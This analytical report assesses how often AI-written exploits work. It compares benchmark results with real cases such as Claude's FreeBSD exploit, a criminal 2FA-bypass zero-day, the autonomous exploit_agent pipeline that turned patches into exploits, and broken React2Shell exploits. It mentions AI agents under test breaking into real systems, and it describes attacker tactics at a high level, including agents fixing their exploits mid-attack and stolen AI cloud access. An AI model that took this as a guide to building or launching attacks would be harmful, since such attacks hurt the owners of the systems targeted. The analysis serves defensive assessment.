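Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* puts the total cost at about $6,283, which is $4,000 more than the fee in its title. If the difference is for the researcher's time, the rate is $200 an hour and labour makes up almost two thirds of the total.

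The target was also easier than an up-to-date browser, because it was nine major versions out of date and Discord's main window lacked the browser's outer sandbox. An attacker would still have needed another flaw, in Discord's website, to deliver the exploit to users. Even so, the project got further than Claude Opus 4.7 did by itself in Lee and Brumley's V8 tests, where the model never built a primitive beyond the engine's own sandbox. One successful project is not enough to tell how much of that difference came from the human guidance, since the researcher, unlike Lee and Brumley's agents, could choose which flaws to exploit.

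Other exploits have needed much less attention. The security firm Calif asked Claude to exploit a newly published flaw in the FreeBSD operating system at 9.45 one morning in March 2026, and had a working exploit by five that afternoon. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs*, Claude worked for about four hours and the person was away from the keyboard for much of the time. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of human effort, so a log should record the hours a person spent on the work.

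The maturity of the software greatly affects how long an exploit takes. In another post, Calif reports that Claude found and exploited a flaw in Ladybird, a young browser with few defences, within hours. The firm says a specialist team may need months to break into just the sandboxed part of Chrome. Hacktron's time was much shorter, at 20 hours, because the researcher attacked an outdated copy through flaws that Google had already disclosed.

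### A reporter's search for a vulnerability

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a security writer for the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, found, tested and reported a vulnerability in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in an add-on for the website software WordPress with more than 40,000 active installations. It could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. A third party confirmed the flaw within a day of his report, and it received a CVE identifier.

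Otto had more help than the headline suggests. Google's Gemini advised him to look for popular software that was not already under intense scrutiny, and suggested WordPress add-ons that manage files. It then told him what to install and which part of the code to search, and explained terms that were new to him. He could not have judged the code alone, but he knew from his job how people find and report vulnerabilities, and roughly which kinds of software attackers had exploited before.

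His story is about discovering a flaw, of a kind that does not require an attacker to control a program's memory. He did not have to get a faulty exploit working against somebody else's system. The story is also a single success, which CyberScoop had more reason to publish than six hours of failed work. It does show that a determined beginner can follow a model's instructions through unfamiliar code and reach a result that specialists accept. However, he could not confidently judge whether the model was right, and relied on those specialists to do so.

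## Comparing test results with exploits found in real attacks

An attacker usually knows less about the target than the researchers running a benchmark do, so benchmark success rates can overstate how often exploits work in real attacks. But attackers choose their targets and discard code that fails, so the exploits that investigators recover may work far more often than the average exploit a model writes.

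### What a laboratory rate leaves out

Real companies change settings, put software behind firewalls, and sometimes install a fix that leaves the version number looking old, as with the sudo flaw that Lotfi and colleagues tested. Suppose an exploit works in 60 per cent of laboratory runs, half of the real targets have the settings it assumes, and defences stop a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The exploit would then work on 0.6 × 0.5 × 2/3, or 20 per cent, of real targets.

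A failed attempt also costs more outside the laboratory, where it can alert the victim. Let p be the chance that an attempt works, and d the chance that a failed one gets the attacker shut out, for instance because the victim's staff block the attack or install the patch. If the attempts are independent and the attacker continues until one of these things happens, the chance of eventual success is

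p / (p + d(1 − p)).

The table takes p as 18 per cent, about the rate for single answers in *PentestEval*.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 18% |

*ExploitGym* allowed unlimited tests and resets, which in effect set d to zero. Even with a realistic d, the formula overstates the attacker's chances, because repeated attempts can't succeed against a target that doesn't have the flaw.

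Some attackers keep their failures private by practising on copies of systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes state-backed groups trying out AI agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems. Google interprets this as an interest in making generated code more reliable before using it. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check proof-of-concept exploits. These groups are running repair loops much like those in the benchmarks, though Google does not report how often the code worked at first or in the end.

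Other attackers let the agent correct itself during the attack. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case that Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, investigated in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems and used agents there to collect other people's login details. The agents scanned for vulnerabilities and fixed problems as they arose, without manual help. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attack traffic came from the victim's own legitimate network addresses, which probably made each failure less likely to end the campaign. The account does not separate exploits from other ways of collecting credentials, so it is better evidence that agents can fix problems in general than that they can repair exploit code.

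Running models also costs money, which Google called one of the main barriers for attackers. Some avoid the cost by stealing access. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that intruders who broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' AI services sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Some benchmarks report the price of each successful exploit, but an attacker using a stolen account doesn't pay it and so has much less reason to care if four runs in five fail.

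### Why the exploits that investigators see look better

A benchmark sets its tasks in advance, including hard ones, whereas attackers can skip anything difficult. Several groups now use open-source AI frameworks built for penetration testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, these frameworks find and exploit low-complexity vulnerabilities and adjust their tactics based on the result of each attempt. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. A model that fails on most kernel flaws could still be very useful to them.

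How reliable an exploit needs to be also depends on the number of targets. If an exploit works on 1 per cent of servers, a campaign against 10,000 of them still compromises about 100. Hultquist explains in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* that criminals often use zero-days in fast mass attacks, because extortion makes it harder to keep using the same flaw for long. Such criminals may prefer an unreliable exploit today to a reliable one next month. An espionage group with a single well-defended target can't trade reliability for speed in this way.

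Investigators who recover exploits from victims' machines see only the ones the attacker chose to use. Suppose an attacker asks a model for 200 exploits, tests them privately and uses the 10 that work. Investigators who recover those 10 will find that they all work, although the model's success rate was 5 per cent. They would need the attacker's own server or chat records to find the other 190.

TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, hit hundreds of organisations. It was launched four days after the disclosure of two flaws in August 2026. The attacker probably used AI tools to build and test the exploits and to draw up a list of targets. The exploits evidently worked, at least after testing, but nobody outside the operation knows how many versions the attacker discarded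 during those four days, who corrected the exploits, or how many organisations the attack failed against.

A lack of known cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. In March 2026, Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Exploits written by models may rarely have worked that year, or they may have worked without leaving any sign that a model wrote them.

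### A criminal zero-day exploit probably written with AI

Google's May report describes the first zero-day exploit used by an attacker that the company believes AI helped to develop. Criminal groups planning a mass attack had a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after a password. Google does not name the target, a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser.

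The evidence for AI authorship is mostly stylistic. The script had detailed help menus, a textbook layout and long explanatory notes like those in teaching material. It also gave the flaw a CVSS severity score that a model had apparently invented. Google says it has "high confidence" that the attacker used a model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

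Those signs are good evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google adds that language models are good at noticing this kind of flaw, which makes discovery by AI plausible but doesn't prove it. A programmer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rules, and conventional scanners tend to miss it because nothing crashes when somebody uses it. The stylistic evidence is also more likely to expose careless attackers, because deleting the notes and the false score would have made the model's involvement much harder to detect.

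The report is less definite about whether the code worked than some of the news coverage. Google writes that the script "enables the user to bypass" the second login step, which implies that it worked, but does not describe any test of the code. The only mistake Google mentions is the invented score, which was in the script's explanatory notes and would not have affected the attack. Google does not mention a person correcting the code.

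SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls the exploit "working" in its headline but says that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. Google's report does not say this. It says that Google's discovery of the plan "may have prevented its use", and that the company then worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and disrupt the campaign. SiliconANGLE may have had another source, and "implementation" could refer to the planned campaign rather than the code. An assessor should therefore not count this exploit as either a confirmed success or an example of faulty code.

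The exploit also required a valid username and password, so attackers running a mass campaign would have needed stolen or guessed credentials for every system. The flaw was in the tool's logic, so the exploit's developers never had to control a program's memory, the step where many attempts in the browser and kernel tests failed.

### A framework that turns patches into exploits

Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that Google had not yet seen attackers run a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. By November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* reported that attackers were using AI frameworks to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each update fixed and build an attack, all without human involvement. The announcement also promotes Google's defensive products and gives no success rate.

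The evidence came from a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It held a system called exploit_agent, connected to several language models, some running on the operator's own computers. According to Help Net Security, the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Hindustan Times adds that it ran continuously and attacked sites still using the old version without human approval. Brumley and colleagues had automated part of this process in 2008, but their system stopped once it had an input that triggered the flaw.

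Google's explanation of why attackers favour working from patches fits the benchmark results. An attacker with a patch can concentrate on the changed lines and the software maker's notes, instead of searching a whole program for a zero-day. In Lee and Brumley's tests, too, the patch made the changed code fairly easy to reach, and exploiting a web flaw may take little more than reaching that code.

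The same server held data stolen from victims, so the operator had broken into at least one system, but may not have used the generated exploits to do it. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, which could have produced some or all of the stolen data. Other scripts removed back doors planted by rival attackers, which suggests that at least some of the victims were easy enough for several groups to break into. A comment in a configuration file described the system as a pilot, so the operator may still have been testing it.

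Even if the system ran "without a human in the loop", somebody had to build it, connect the models, choose which applications to watch and presumably fix it when it broke. A person could also have spent weeks correcting early exploits before leaving the system to run alone. To calculate a repair share, an assessor would need the system's logs, including the exploits that failed and any later versions that worked. The finding does show that at least one attacker considered the output good enough to launch without reading it first, though a failed attack on one website probably mattered little to that attacker.

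In 2026, AI agents under test also broke into real systems without a person repairing their code. The research organisation METR described this in its August 2026 report on the attack against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Most attacks with the newer frameworks are noisy. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces in code that help defenders recognise them. In terms of the formula above, the agents make many attempts quickly, but each failure is more likely to give them away. That works on neglected websites, but the same agent might soon be caught in a monitored network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report. This forecast implies that the company did not yet regard the attacks it had seen as sophisticated.

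### Broken exploits after the React and PHP patches

Failed exploits usually stay on the attacker's computer, but some people publish them. On 3 December 2025 the makers of React, a widely used code library for building websites, released a patch for a flaw that became known as React2Shell. The flaw had the highest possible severity score and let outsiders run commands on a server without logging in. Within hours people were posting code they said would exploit it.

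The first React2Shell exploits on GitHub were almost all useless AI-generated code, according to Baines, in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*. Baines works at VulnCheck, a security company whose staff review public exploits by hand before adding them to a database. On the afternoon of 4 December, a researcher published a working proof of concept. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* by Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw, says this was around 30 hours after disclosure. The security company Rapid7 confirmed the same day that the code worked (Rapid7, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025). By the next morning, the US government had added the flaw to its list of flaws known to be exploited by attackers.

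The patch was one likely reason for the bad start. Miggo's *Red herrings and AI slop* explains that it ran to about 700 lines and mixed the real fix with many unrelated changes. Researchers spent time on some of these changes because they looked suspicious, but none led to a working attack. An exploit built on one of them has wrong exploit logic, so debugging could not have made it work. Both people and models made this mistake, so it is poor evidence of a weakness specific to AI, but it does show how a patch can mislead any system that starts by comparing the old code with the new, as exploit_agent did.

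By noon on 10 December VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits from the code-sharing site GitHub and blocked 127. It is tempting to read this as a success rate of 50 per cent for AI-written exploits, close to the 41 per cent of published exploits with code that worked directly for Dang and colleagues. The counts can't support that reading, for several reasons:

- Baines describes the rejected half as broken, misleading or otherwise unusable, and does not say how much of it a model wrote. Models may also have written some of the approved code.
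- The approved half includes scanners and a tool that only checks for the flaw, so approval does not always mean that the code gives an attacker control.
- Many of the approved exploits appeared after the working proof of concept, and developers were refining one another's code. Copying a working exploit is a much easier task than writing the first one.

The failure rate before 4 December would be more useful to an assessor, because nobody had a working public example to copy, but Baines gives no count for that period. That rate would also mostly reflect people who publish quickly, some of whom may never have tested their code. A patient attacker with an agent and a private copy of React might have done better and would have had no reason to publish.

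The bad exploits delayed attackers who depended on public code. During the first day, a novice could have tried one after another without success and without knowing why. The delay was short, and once working code existed, anyone who found the right version had little left to repair. Popularity was only a rough guide to which version worked, since 93 of the 128 approved exploits had been bookmarked by at most one person. Some of the fake exploits that VulnCheck sees are malicious, so running an unknown one can also compromise the person who downloads it.

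Defenders had different problems. VulnCheck's staff had to read all 255 submissions, which Baines says was a greater volume than the company had ever reviewed before. Trend Micro, another security company, identified nearly 145 exploits of varying quality and warned that misconceptions about the flaw could lead organisations to set up defences that don't work. A company that tests its own server with a broken exploit may also conclude that the server is safe because nothing happens.

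PointGuard AI's *AI-Generated Malware Exploits React2Shell Vulnerability* describes later attacks in which a toolkit written with language models exploited the React2Shell flaw to run commands and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The evidence came from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers leave exposed to observe attackers' methods. PointGuard AI, a security vendor reporting other researchers' work, presents the case as proof that low-skilled attackers can now produce malware quickly. That may be right, but working exploits had been public since early December, so the model could have adapted one instead of working out the attack itself. Honeypots are also easy targets, and they record only the code that attackers chose to launch.

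People still post many broken exploits, even though models have improved. The makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of non-working proofs of concept then appeared online, and Help Net Security reports that security staff had to check each one. TechRadar says AI probably wrote them. Nobody reports how many working exploits appeared alongside them, so this episode can't be used to calculate a failure rate for the models of late 2026. A model can now write a plausible exploit in minutes, and a person can post it without testing it on a vulnerable server.
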